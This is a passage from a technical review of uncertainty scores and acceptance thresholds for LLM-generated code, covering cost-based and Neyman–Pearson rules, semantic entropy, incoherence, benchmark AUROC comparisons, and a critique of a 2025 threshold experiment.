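The expected score for answering is positive exactly when p, the probability that the answer is correct, is greater than the target t. This is the same cost rule, with a reward of b = 1 for a correct answer and a penalty of a = t/(1 − t) for a wrong one. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 0.5 and 9 points for a target of 0.9. For a target of 0.75, the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.

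Ideally the penalty would reflect the harm a mistake does. Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical for a general benchmark, because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They would accept a somewhat arbitrary target as long as the instructions state it, since a single model could then be the best at every target. A company that runs one coding system knows its application and users, so it has a better chance of choosing a penalty that reflects the harm.

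"Why Language Models Hallucinate" recommends adding confidence targets to established tests like SWE-bench, and checking whether a model's accuracy and error rate change as they should when the target changes. It leaves open whether existing models would pass this check. Since the wording of a prompt can change how often a model refuses, an operator should not assume that a model told to answer only above 90% confidence will do so.

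### Capping the false positive rate

An operator who cannot assign a cost to a wrong program can instead limit the share of wrong programs accepted. Under the Neyman–Pearson criterion, from statistical hypothesis testing, the operator keeps the FPR at or below a chosen level and accepts as many correct programs as possible within that limit. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) gives 5% as an example of this limit.

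The Neyman–Pearson lemma identifies the best policy for a given limit. Each score has a ratio, which is its frequency among correct programs divided by its frequency among wrong ones. The best policy accepts the programs with the highest ratios first and stops at the limit. *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* (2011) notes that people who have to learn from data don't know this ratio. But if a lower uncertainty score always means a higher ratio, the best policy is a threshold on the score.

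Every cap on the FPR implies a cost ratio, even if nobody has stated one. *A layman's note on a class of frequentist hypothesis testing problems* (2015) analyzes a test whose two hypotheses give bell curves two standard deviations apart. Suppose an uncertainty score separates correct programs from wrong ones this well (an AUROC of 0.92) and half of the programs are correct. A 5% cap then lets through 64% of the correct programs. This threshold minimizes expected cost only if accepting a wrong program costs about 3.6 times as much as rejecting a correct one.

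If accepting a wrong program costs the same as withholding a correct one, the best threshold is looser than the 5% cap. It accepts 16% of the wrong programs, withholds 16% of the correct ones, and costs about 23% less. If accepting a wrong program costs 99 times as much as withholding a correct one (a = 99b), the best threshold is much stricter. It accepts 0.05% of the wrong programs and 10% of the correct ones, and the 5% cap would cost more than five times as much.

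The main argument against caps is that it is better to minimise a weighted sum of the two error rates. *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors* (2024) reviews three independent lines of work that all arrived at this approach, and cites the statistician DeGroot, who thought it more reasonable than fixing one rate and minimising the other. The argument is convincing when the costs are known. When estimates of *a* differ twentyfold, as in the lost-data example, a cap at least gives people a limit they can agree on and check. They can also work out the cost ratio it implies and ask whether they believe it.

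### Capping the error rate among accepted programs

Capping the error rate among accepted programs at 5% is a different policy, and how much the two policies differ depends on the base rate. The table uses the same score, with an AUROC of 0.92.

| Base rate | Error rate among accepted when the FPR is 5% | FPR when the error rate among accepted is 5% | Correct programs accepted when the error rate among accepted is 5% |
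|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23.8% | 0.3% | 23% |
| 50% | 7.3% | 2.8% | 54% |
| 80% | 1.9% | 18% | 86% |

The FPR cap always accepts 64% of the correct programs here. It limits the fraction of the model's wrong programs that get past the filter. This fraction is useful for comparing filters because it stays the same when the base rate changes, provided the wrong programs still score as they did before.

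The other cap limits the share of accepted programs that are incorrect. It becomes easier to meet as models improve. If 95% of the programs are correct to begin with, the system can accept all of them and still meet a 5% limit, although its FPR is then 100%.

Neither cap can replace the other. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) likewise points out that when a classifier can abstain, limiting the overall error rate among its decisions does not generally keep the error rate low for each class.

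A limit on the average error rate also allows individual programs that are much less reliable than the average. In this example, with a base rate of 80% and a 5% limit, the last programs accepted have only a 77% chance of being correct, but the many safer programs accepted before them keep the average within the limit. Chow's rule with a cut-off of 0.95 would withhold these last programs because it applies the cut-off to each program separately. A limit on the average suits an operator who cares about the total number of errors, but the individual cut-off is safer if each accepted program runs on its own with production access.

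### How the base rate moves the most accurate cut-off

Many researchers choose the threshold that gives the highest accuracy. Write π for the base rate, since b now stands for a cost. With the TPR as the share of correct programs accepted:

accuracy = π × TPR + (1 − π) × (1 − FPR)

Raising the threshold slightly increases both the TPR and the FPR. This raises accuracy by π times the increase in the TPR and lowers it by (1 − π) times the increase in the FPR. At the best threshold these two effects cancel, so the increase in the TPR divided by the increase in the FPR equals (1 − π)/π. The ratio of the two increases is the slope of the ROC curve, which plots the TPR against the FPR as the threshold rises from withholding everything to accepting everything. For a good score, the curve starts steep and then flattens.

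| Base rate (π) | Slope at the best threshold | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | Accuracy of the better of "accept all" and "withhold all" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 62% | 4.5% | 88.8% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 84% | 16% | 84.1% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 95% | 38% | 88.8% | 80% |

These figures again come from the score with an AUROC of 0.92. The score separates correct programs from wrong ones equally well in every row, but the most accurate threshold at a base rate of 0.8 accepts more than eight times as large a share of the wrong programs as the one at 0.2. Real models differ this much in base rate. The pass@1 figures that He and colleagues measured on LiveCodeBench would give a slope of 2.24 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 0.21 for Claude Opus 4.5.

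If the costs are unequal, the slope at the best threshold is (a/b) × (1 − π)/π, so changing the base rate has the same effect on the threshold as changing the costs. With a at 99b and a base rate of 0.2, the slope is 396 and the best threshold accepts less than 0.5% of tasks, so the operator needs a better model or a better score.

### Thresholds tuned on a balanced sample

Discarding wrong programs until half the sample is correct changes the threshold that maximises accuracy. If only 20% of the programs were correct originally, balancing the sample means keeping one wrong program in four. Each remaining wrong program stands for four but counts only once when the policy accepts it, which has the same effect as setting a to a quarter of b. By the cost rule, the resulting cut-off is a probability of 0.2 on the original programs, not 0.5.

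With the example score, this threshold accepts 84% of the correct programs and 16% of the wrong ones. On the balanced sample, 16% of the programs it accepts are wrong. On the original programs, 43% of those it accepts are wrong, compared with 23% at the threshold that is most accurate for them. For maximum accuracy, a threshold tuned on a balanced sample is too lenient when most programs are wrong and too strict when most are correct.

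A researcher who knows the original base rate can correct for this by counting each remaining wrong program four times, because there were originally four wrong programs for each one kept. The threshold that minimises the weighted number of mistakes then suits the original mix, although having fewer wrong programs adds sampling noise.

### Why better models make the most accurate threshold more lenient

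As models improve, the most accurate threshold gets closer to accepting everything. With the same example score and a base rate of 0.95, it accepts 68% of the wrong programs, and its accuracy is 96.0%, only one point better than accepting everything. At a base rate of 0.99, it accepts 90% of the wrong programs. If even the most uncertain programs are more likely to be correct than wrong, accepting everything is the most accurate policy. A weaker score would reach that point at a lower base rate.

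The accuracy rule is sensible if the two mistakes cost the same. If accepting a wrong program costs much more than withholding a correct one, the rule leaves the operator with almost no filter, even though a useful one is available. With a = 99b and a base rate of 0.95, the threshold with the lowest expected cost for the example score accepts 57% of the correct programs and 3.4% of the wrong ones, so only about 0.3% of the accepted programs are wrong. This threshold withholds many more correct programs than the accuracy rule does, but at these costs the reduction in accepted wrong programs outweighs that loss.

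In practice, the score may also become less useful, because the remaining mistakes may be ones the better model makes consistently. The ROC curve then changes along with the base rate.

### Probabilities and rankings

The rule p ≥ a/(a + b) works only if the probability p is calibrated. For example, about 90% of the programs to which a system assigns a probability of 0.9 must be correct. Raw uncertainty scores do not have this property, so a semantic entropy of 0.7 does not mean that the program has a 70% chance of being wrong.

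Overconfidence is especially harmful when the cut-off is high. Suppose a is 99b and the system assigns 0.99 to programs that are correct only 90% of the time. Accepting one of them has an expected cost of 9.9b, while withholding it would cost 0.9b. Training can worsen calibration. Kalai and colleagues reproduce measurements from OpenAI in which GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterwards.

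The simplest way to calibrate a score is to group labelled programs with similar scores and calculate the share of correct programs in each group. A new program's probability of being correct is then estimated as the share for its group. This estimate only needs to be accurate near the cut-off. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that with a cut-off of 0.8, whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96 makes no difference to the decision to abstain.

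Calibration cannot separate programs that have the same score, and the strictest possible threshold is zero, the score when all the samples behave identically. If 95% of the programs with that score are correct, an operator with a = 99b should withhold even these, because 0.95 is below the required probability of 0.99. To accept any program, the operator needs further evidence, such as more tests or a different score.

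*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of data. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) considers exact probabilities impossible to obtain in practice. It describes an alternative based on the ROC curve, in which the developer tries different thresholds and keeps the one with the lowest total cost. This method is equivalent to Chow's rule in theory and has performed better on real datasets.

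For code, the developer would count the accepted wrong programs and withheld correct ones at each value of τ, multiply the counts by a and b, and add the results. This requires known costs and a sample with the same base rate as the real tasks, but no probabilities. The score only has to rank the programs well.

A developer can cap the FPR without knowing the costs or having a sample with a representative base rate. The developer sorts the labelled programs by score and raises τ until the next step would push the FPR over the cap. With 700 wrong programs and a cap of 5%, the policy can accept at most 35 of them. Squaring every score would change the value of τ but not which programs the policy accepts. A cap on the error rate among accepted programs works the same way, except that the sample must have a representative base rate.

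A threshold that just meets the cap on the sample can still exceed the cap on new tasks. The review *Imbalanced classification* (2020) warns that the chance of this is substantial and describes procedures that set a stricter threshold to allow for it.

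## Benchmark comparisons of the uncertainty scores

The example score, with an AUROC of 0.92, is better than most real ones. On LiveCodeBench, the best scores reach 0.84 to 0.87, and some that work well on ordinary text perform about as well as guessing. If the scores again follow two bell curves, a score with an AUROC of 0.84 lets through 41% of the correct programs when the FPR is capped at 5%, compared with 64% for the example score, and no choice of threshold can make up the difference.

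### Token probabilities

A language model writes a program as a series of tokens, which are short pieces of text, and gives each one a probability. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole program, and adding their logarithms gives its log-probability. Longer programs look less certain on this measure. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a program of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.6%, and one of 200 tokens only 0.004%. Researchers correct for length by averaging the tokens' log-probabilities, which gives both programs the same score, equivalent to a probability of 0.95 per token.

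Averaging token probabilities can hide the one token that breaks the program. If 199 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and one has 0.2, their geometric mean is still 0.98. Some scores therefore use only the least certain token. Others use the entropy at each step, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens.

In Sharma and David's passenger-counting example, one model wrote three correct programs, with log-probabilities of about −585, −582 and −624. Another model wrote three wrong ones, with −443, −850 and −918, so the most probable of the six programs was wrong. Within a single model, the probability of the top-ranked program had a correlation of only 0.02 to 0.17 with the share of tests it passed, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one.

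A useful uncertainty score should correlate strongly and negatively with correctness. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* reports correlations ranging from −0.43 to +0.27 for token-level entropy across seven open models. The correlation was positive for three of the models, meaning that their programs with higher entropy tended to pass more tests. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) found that entropy scores for passing and failing programs from the model OpenCoder overlapped heavily, even when the score was based on the highest 10% of entropy values.

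Scores based on the least certain point in the program do better. In *Functional Entropy*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) compared many scores on five models from OpenAI and Google. On LiveCodeBench, the entropy at the least certain position had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.80, compared with 0.58 to 0.76 for the length-corrected probability. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) also starts from the idea that one wrong token can break a program. Its token-entropy score matched the best multi-sample baseline on Qwen3-14B with less than a third of the computation. Qwen3-14B is also the model with the +0.27 correlation, so how the token probabilities are summarised seems to matter a great deal.

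None of these scores can be computed if the provider withholds the model's probabilities. *Code-MUE* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2026) names GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro as examples of closed models that often do not expose them.

### Semantic entropy

Token probabilities also mix up two kinds of uncertainty, about what to say and about how to say it. In an example from *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023), a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over the three answers is 0.94, but it falls to 0.33 if the first two count as one answer with probability 0.9.

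Semantic entropy is this second figure. The system samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning into clusters, and adds up the probabilities in each cluster. With p for the probability of a cluster, the score is:

semantic entropy = −Σ p × log p

The score is highest when the answers spread evenly over many clusters. Kuhn and colleagues treated two answers as having the same meaning if each followed from the other, as judged by a small language model trained for that task.

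If the model's probabilities are unavailable, p can be the share of samples in the cluster. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) calls this version discrete semantic entropy and reports that it performed about as well as the version that uses probabilities. For code, *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* found that the two versions have nearly identical correlations with correctness for all seven models, mostly between −0.60 and −0.74. An operator who can draw several samples per task therefore loses little by ignoring the probabilities.

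### Mutual information from repeated prompting

Semantic entropy is also high when a request has several right answers. If a task allows two behaviours and the model produces each half the time, the entropy is 0.69 even though every program is correct.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proposed a score in 2024 that tries to exclude this case. The system asks the model once, adds its answer to the prompt, and asks again. If the model knows the subject, its own earlier answer should have little influence on the next one. A model that is guessing will tend to follow what is already in the prompt. The score is the mutual information between the first answer i and the second answer t:

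mutual information = Σ P(i, t) × ln [P(i, t) / (P(i) × P(t))]

For example, a model might have two possible answers, each equally likely at first. If its second answer does not depend on the first, all four combinations have a probability of 0.25 and the mutual information score is 0. If the second always repeats the first, two combinations each have a probability of 0.5 and the score is 0.69. Semantic entropy is 0.69 in both cases. Under the abstention policy built on this score, the model declines to answer when the mutual information is above a threshold.

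Sharma and David adapted both scores to code. For gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on easy LiveCodeBench problems, semantic entropy had a correlation of −0.56 with the share of tests passed, while mutual information had a correlation of only −0.22. They suggest that the problems were unambiguous, which left little for mutual information to correct. It might do better on vague requests from real users, but they did not test any.

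### Deciding which programs behave the same

Both scores depend on how the programs are clustered, and clustering methods made for text fail badly on code. Ren and colleagues give the example of one function that finds the largest number in a list and another that finds the smallest. They differ in a single comparison sign, so a text-based measure rates them as almost identical, although they do opposite things. When Bouchard and colleagues applied the original sentence-comparison method to programs, it put nearly all of them into one cluster. The resulting semantic entropy performed close to guessing in Python, Java and SQL, with one exception.

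Sharma and David replaced sentence comparison with symbolic execution. A tool runs each program on symbols that stand for any input, and records what the program computes on each path and the conditions under which it takes that path. The tool then searches for an input on which two programs differ. In principle this covers every input, but no tool can decide equivalence for all programs, so the search has a time limit.

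If the tool finds no difference within ten seconds, the two programs count as equivalent. Complex wrong programs can end up in one cluster because the tool ran out of time, which lowers their uncertainty and makes the policy more likely to accept them. The clustering rule makes this worse. If program A matches B and B matches C, all three join the same cluster. So if B is too complex to analyse, A and C can end up together even when the tool has found an input that separates them. Treating undecided pairs as different would withhold more correct programs, but it would be safer when wrong code could do serious harm.

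*Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* found that symbolic execution gave a much weaker correlation with correctness on all four models than a simpler method, which runs the programs on the same inputs and groups those with identical outputs. Symbolic execution had 30 seconds for each comparison, and complex programs often exceeded that limit. Without instructions about which inputs are valid, it could also classify programs as different because they handled an impossible input differently, such as an array with a negative length.

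He and colleagues also use this simpler method. They sample ten programs and run each on ten inputs made by randomly altering example inputs. Two wrong programs can agree on all ten inputs and differ elsewhere, but using up to 1,000 inputs did not improve the results. The example inputs came from the benchmark's own tests. When the researchers generated inputs without those tests, the AUROC of their best score on LiveCodeBench fell from 0.844 to 0.787. The lower figure is more relevant to an operator who has no tests.

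When code can't be run safely, a language model can judge whether two programs would produce the same outputs. Bouchard and colleagues use the term "functional entropy" for semantic entropy computed with such a judge. Running the programs showed that more than 93% of those in a cluster belonged together. The judge more often separated equivalent programs, an error that affected 10–18% of the Python programs and possibly as many as 45% of the SQL queries. This raises the uncertainty scores of correct code, so it reduces coverage more than safety.

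### Why the formula matters as much as the threshold

In the passenger example, the clusters of the three wrong programs had probabilities of 0.9995, 0.0004 and 0.0001. Sharma and David get their score of about 7.4 by summing −log₁₀ p over the clusters, without weighting each term by p. Shannon entropy, which includes that weighting, is about 0.005 using natural logarithms. By that measure the model looks almost certain, and a threshold of 2 would accept its wrong program.

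The unweighted formula probably goes back to Kuhn and colleagues, who define semantic entropy with probability weights but estimate it by averaging −log p equally over the clusters. An equal average would be correct over samples, because likelier clusters would appear more often, but each distinct cluster appears only once. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* restored the weights. Sharma and David's version leaves out both the weights and the division by the number of clusters.

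| Formula | Clusters of 0.9995, 0.0004 and 0.0001 | Three equal clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of −log p, base 10 (as printed) | 7.4 | 1.4 |
| Sum of −log p, natural logarithm | 17.0 | 3.3 |
| Average of −log p over clusters, natural logarithm | 5.7 | 1.1 |
| Shannon entropy, natural logarithm | 0.005 | 1.1 |

With the printed formula, a threshold of 2 withholds the first program but accepts one whose samples form three equal clusters, the most uncertain case possible with three samples. If only the base of the logarithm were changed, the same threshold would withhold both. Shannon entropy for three samples never exceeds 1.1, so with that score the threshold would accept every program.

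The formulas also rank programs differently, so rescaling the threshold does not solve the problem. Suppose five samples split into two clusters. The printed formula gives 0.80 for a split of four to one and 0.62 for three to two, so it scores the more divided samples as less uncertain. Shannon entropy gives 0.50 and 0.67, which is the sensible order. To reuse a published threshold, readers therefore need the exact formula, the base of the logarithm and the number of samples.

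The unweighted formula leads to the right decision in the passenger example because the probability of 0.9995 was misleading. Replacing the model's probabilities with one third for each program also works, since the Shannon entropy is then at its maximum.

The paper also miscalculates mutual information for the same three programs. The result is 2.18, but mutual information cannot exceed 1.10 for three clusters, or 0.005 with these cluster probabilities. The nine joint probabilities sum to 1.09 instead of 1. These errors are in a worked example, and the software used for the experiments may have been correct.

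### Distance between behaviours

Entropy does not measure how much two clusters differ. Programs that disagree on one input in ten count the same as programs that disagree on all of them. He and colleagues therefore define the distance d between two clusters as the share of inputs on which their outputs differ. An input on which both programs crash counts as 0.6 of a difference if the errors are the same and 0.8 if they are different.

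Semantic Distance Entropy (SDE) multiplies the probabilities of each pair of clusters by the distance between them, and adds up the results:

SDE = Σ pᵢ × pⱼ × dᵢⱼ, over all pairs of clusters

Dominant Semantic Distance Entropy (DSDE) measures only how far the other clusters are from the one containing the program that the user would receive:

DSDE = Σ pᵢ × (distance of cluster i from the served program's cluster), over all other clusters

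The paper compares two tasks. In each, the ten programs split into clusters of eight and two. The first task was to replace every digit of a number with the number's largest digit. The two clusters differed on one input in ten, because two programs crashed on a negative number. The served program was in the cluster of eight and correct. In the second task, which simulates pouring water between a glass and a mug, the clusters disagreed on every input and all ten programs were wrong.

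| | Digit task | Glass-and-mug task |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Distance between clusters | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| SDE | 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.016 | 0.8 × 0.2 × 1.00 = 0.16 |
| DSDE | 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02 | 0.8 × 1.00 = 0.80 |

Distance explains only part of the forty-fold difference in DSDE. In the second task, the served program happened to be in the cluster of two, so the other eight programs counted against it. DSDE would have been 0.20 if the served program had come from the larger cluster. Serving a program from the larger cluster is generally an easy improvement, although in this task that program was also wrong.

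### Incoherence and its lower bound

Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, propose a score with a mathematical link to correctness. Incoherence is the probability that two randomly drawn programs give different outputs on a random input. If a task has only one correct output for each input, at least one of two disagreeing programs must be wrong. The probability that either is wrong is at most twice the probability that one is, so:

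incoherence ≤ 2 × error

Here the error is the probability that a random program gives the wrong output on a random input. If the incoherence is 0.4, the error must be at least 0.2.

Across 16 models, with ten programs per task, incoherence was above zero on 69% of the MBPP tasks (basic Python problems) where the model made any mistake, and on 66% of such tasks in HumanEval. Disagreement between programs shows that at least one is wrong, but programs can also agree on a wrong answer. On the MBPP tasks where incoherence was zero, the average error was still 19%, compared with 30% overall.

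More variety in the programs exposes more mistakes. For GPT-4o on MBPP, generating two programs per task detected 40% of the faulty tasks, ten detected 72%, and fifty detected 81% but took five times as much compute as ten. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0, which makes the model's choices more random, increased detection from 54% to 81% with almost no extra compute.

The paper's claim that the method never produces false positives applies to the model's performance on a task, not to an individual program. If nine of ten programs are correct and one is wrong, incoherence correctly indicates that the model sometimes fails, but a policy that withholds whenever incoherence is above zero would withhold a correct program nine times in ten. The guarantee also does not cover wrong programs that the policy accepts.

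### AUROC by model and difficulty

He et al. tested four closed models on all 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems. The right-hand columns give the AUROC of DSDE at each difficulty level.

| Model | Pass@1 | SDE | DSDE | DSDE, easy | DSDE, medium | DSDE, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 30.8% | 0.827 | 0.844 | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.831 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.2% | 0.826 | 0.844 | 0.796 | 0.752 | 0.829 |
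| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 60.5% | 0.794 | 0.808 | 0.730 | 0.762 | 0.737 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.7% | 0.818 | 0.825 | 0.482 | 0.733 | 0.839 |

For the first three models, the AUROC over all problems is higher than the AUROC within any single difficulty level, so the score partly reflects how hard a problem is. A company whose tasks are all about equally difficult should therefore expect a lower AUROC than this overall figure.

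On easy problems, DSDE was no better than guessing for Claude Opus 4.5, and SDE and three other scores also had AUROCs below 0.5. The model solved 95.3% of these problems, and He and colleagues attributed the result to the small number of failures. If about a third of the benchmark is easy, the model failed roughly 16 problems, which gives an AUROC near 0.5 a standard error of about 0.07. That is too small to make a true value of 0.8 look like 0.48. More likely, the model made most of its mistakes consistently, or the tests were faulty.

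The scores also do worse on longer, more realistic programs. For GPT-4o-mini, the AUROC of DSDE was 0.75 on MBPP but 0.67 on BigCodeBench, whose tasks involve software libraries and often allow several valid outputs. For BigCodeBench, the researchers grouped programs by whether their outputs met conditions in the specification. If the scores of correct and incorrect programs followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that capped the FPR at 5% would accept only about 15% of the correct programs at an AUROC of 0.67.

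Differences between programming languages can be large too. Bouchard and colleagues tested Python on LiveCodeBench, Java on translated MBPP problems and SQL on database queries. Each range covers their five models.

| Score | Python | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional entropy | 0.83–0.86 | 0.63–0.70 | 0.67–0.84 |
| Entropy at the least certain token | 0.77–0.80 | 0.63–0.67 | 0.62–0.71 |
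| Length-corrected probability | 0.58–0.76 | 0.55–0.64 | 0.53–0.68 |

In Java, functional entropy is barely better than a token score that needs only one program. In Python, the extra samples are worth generating if wrong code would have serious consequences. Sampling can also be fast. With three programs and three inputs per task, DSDE on GPT-4o-mini still had an AUROC of 0.783 and took about two seconds, compared with 5.7 seconds for ten of each.

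Ren and colleagues link programs that behave alike in a graph and calculate an entropy from the whole graph as their uncertainty score. They report AUROCs above 0.85 on several benchmarks, and rank correlations with correctness as strong as −0.98. These are the best results from eight models and four kinds of task, so they do not indicate what an operator should expect on average. *Code Is More Than Text* reports averages over five models. Combining token entropy with the consistency of the programs' behaviour and of their pseudo-code plans gave an AUROC of 0.776, compared with 0.696 for the best method taken from work on text.

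### Conflicting results for the same score

Semantic entropy is a weak baseline in some papers and nearly the best score in others. The results below are all for GPT-4o-mini on LiveCodeBench.

| How the method groups programs | AUROC of semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| Sentence-comparison model (Bouchard and colleagues) | 0.50–0.53 |
| Language model as judge (He and colleagues) | 0.607 |
| Identical outputs on shared inputs (He and colleagues) | 0.824 |
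| Language model judging functional equivalence (Bouchard and colleagues) | 0.859 |

The third figure comes from a check of execution time limits in the appendix to He and colleagues' paper. They do not say how they formed the clusters there, but the score changes with the time limit, so it must depend on running the programs. On the same programs, SDE had an AUROC of 0.826 and DSDE 0.844. Most of the improvement over the 0.607 baseline therefore comes from running the programs, and measuring distance adds at most 0.02.

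The difference of 0.25 between two language-model judges is harder to explain. Bouchard and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.0 and He and colleagues at 0.6, but when He and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.2 to 0.8, the AUROC of DSDE changed by only 0.07. In Bouchard and colleagues' tests, using a weaker judge lowered AUROC by up to 0.07. The judge's instructions probably matter as well. Bouchard and colleagues ask whether two programs would give the same outputs for all valid inputs, which is more precise than asking whether they mean the same thing.

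As Valentin and colleagues define it, incoherence is exactly twice SDE on the same inputs, leaving crashes aside, so the two scores should rank tasks identically. Yet He and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.534 for incoherence and 0.826 for SDE on GPT-4o-mini. They describe incoherence differently, as comparing the other programs with the top-ranked one and recording only whether they agree. Their baseline may therefore have measured something else, so its low score is poor evidence against incoherence.

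Some of the other baseline figures also look doubtful. At every difficulty level, a competing score, HonestCoder, has the same AUROC for GPT-3.5-Turbo as for GPT-4o-mini. This is unlikely to happen by chance when the two models' pass rates are so different, so one set of figures may have been copied from the other.

### Mistakes that every sample shares

Clustering methods cannot detect a mistake that every sample shares. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* measured how often samples share mistakes on easy LiveCodeBench problems, using six sampled programs per problem. Among problems where at least three of the six programs were wrong, at least five shared the same wrong behaviour in 31% of cases for GLM4-9B and 49% for Qwen3-8B.

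Mixing three programs from each model reduced the share to 6%, because the two models rarely made the same mistake. Ensemble semantic entropy applies this idea by pooling the clusters of several models before calculating the entropy. If two models each produce a single behaviour, but the two behaviours differ, each model has an entropy of 0 and the pool has an entropy of 0.69.

The gain from adding a second model depends on the pair. The uncertainty score's correlation with correctness was −0.67 for Qwen3-8B alone and −0.74 when it was paired with GLM4-9B, but GLM4-9B alone also reached −0.74. For gpt-oss-20B, adding a model from another family strengthened the correlation from −0.60 to −0.71, compared with −0.67 for the second model alone. Models trained on similar data may share more mistakes than these did.

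Scores designed to avoid the computation that sampling requires have done poorly. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* tested five methods on three small models. One was a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether semantic entropy would be high. The probe's score correlated only weakly with correctness, but this is not strong evidence against semantic entropy itself, because the probe only estimates it. The best method was to ask the model whether its program was correct and use the probability of the answer "True", over several samples.

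In the same study, letting the model rewrite programs with high uncertainty lowered pass@1 in 11 of 12 configurations, by 3 to 10 percentage points. Rewriting in response to verification raised it by 6 to 26 points on HumanEval. A weak score can therefore do harm if it triggers changes to working code, so it is better used to choose which programs to verify.

There is little evidence about the newest models. Claude Opus 4.5 is the strongest model with a reported AUROC in these comparisons, and considerably better models have since replaced it. The scores can still be useful for larger models. Semantic entropy had a correlation of −0.63 for Qwen3-Coder-485B and −0.68 for gpt-oss-120B, about the same as for much smaller models. But the tasks people let an agent do unsupervised are probably those it nearly always gets right, and on such tasks Claude Opus 4.5's few failures were indistinguishable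 from its successes.

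## The 2025 experiment that chose the threshold by maximum accuracy

In 2025, Sharma and David tested how a policy performs at one particular threshold, which an AUROC doesn't show. They chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on labelled tasks, and reported that only 0.01% of the policy's decisions were false positives, which they describe as near zero. But the figures in their table don't add up, and the real share was probably between 1% and 2%.

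### Tasks, samples and labels

Sharma and David used gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct because some of their scores need token probabilities, which OpenAI's newer models did not return. Their version of LiveCodeBench had 831 problems, of which 239 were easy, 332 medium and 260 hard. The model wrote five programs for each problem. The researchers ran only the top-ranked one on the benchmark's tests, and counted a test as failed if it took more than five seconds. They labelled a program correct if it passed more than 90% of its tests.

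They compared three scores:

- the entropy over behaviour clusters, weighted by length-corrected token probabilities
- the same entropy with equal weight for each of the five programs
- the probability of the top-ranked program alone, as a baseline

The researchers chose the two entropy scores and the model because these did best in earlier experiments on the same benchmark, so the results probably look slightly better than they would on new tasks.

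Most of the programs were wrong. On average the model passed 47.2% of the tests on easy problems, 25.2% on medium ones and 17.8% on hard ones. The researchers therefore discarded wrong programs at random to balance the sample. They don't report how many programs remained, or whether exactly half were correct. A threshold tuned on a sample with wrong programs removed accepts more programs than the most accurate threshold for the original set would.

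Finally, they chose and tested the threshold by two-fold cross-validation, with half of the remaining programs in each fold.

### Five samples allow seven scores

With equal weights, the score depends only on the sizes of the clusters, and five programs can be split into seven combinations of sizes. The table gives the score for each combination under the formula printed in the paper and under ordinary Shannon entropy.

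| Cluster sizes | Printed formula (base 10) | Shannon entropy (natural logarithm) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 3, 2 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 1.62 | 0.95 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 2.49 | 1.33 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3.49 | 1.61 |

The threshold can therefore produce at most eight policies, including one that withholds everything. An operator who wants an FPR of 1% may find that one policy gives 0.5% and the next gives 6%. Ten samples would divide in 42 ways and allow finer steps.

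Weighting by token probabilities gives many more possible scores, but a task on which all five programs behave alike still always scores 0.

### The threshold search

Sharma and David say that they selected the threshold with the highest accuracy, but not which values they tried or how they settled ties. This version tries every score that occurs in the data, and prefers the stricter threshold in a tie:

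1. Score each task, and label its top-ranked program correct or wrong.
2. Discard wrong programs at random until about half of the sample is correct.
3. Split the sample at random into halves A and B.
4. List the candidate thresholds: one below the lowest score in A, then each distinct score in A.
5. For each candidate, accept the programs in A that score at or below it. Add the accepted correct programs to the withheld wrong ones, and divide by the size of A.
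6. Keep the candidate with the highest accuracy.
7. Apply it to B, and count the accuracy, false positives and false negatives.
8. Swap A and B, repeat steps 4 to 7, and average the two sets of results.

Suppose a model has solved 6 of 20 tasks. Discarding 8 of the 14 wrong programs leaves 12 programs, of which 6 are correct and 6 are wrong. The uncertainty scores are Shannon entropies.

| Score in half A | Program | Score in half B | Program |
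|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | correct | 0 | correct |
| 0 | correct | 0 | wrong |
| 0.50 | wrong | 0.50 | correct |
| 0.67 | correct | 0.95 | correct |
| 1.05 | wrong | 1.33 | wrong |
| 1.61 | wrong | 1.61 | wrong |

The search on half A gives:

| Threshold | Correct accepted | Wrong accepted | Wrong withheld | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3/6 = 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5/6 = 83% |
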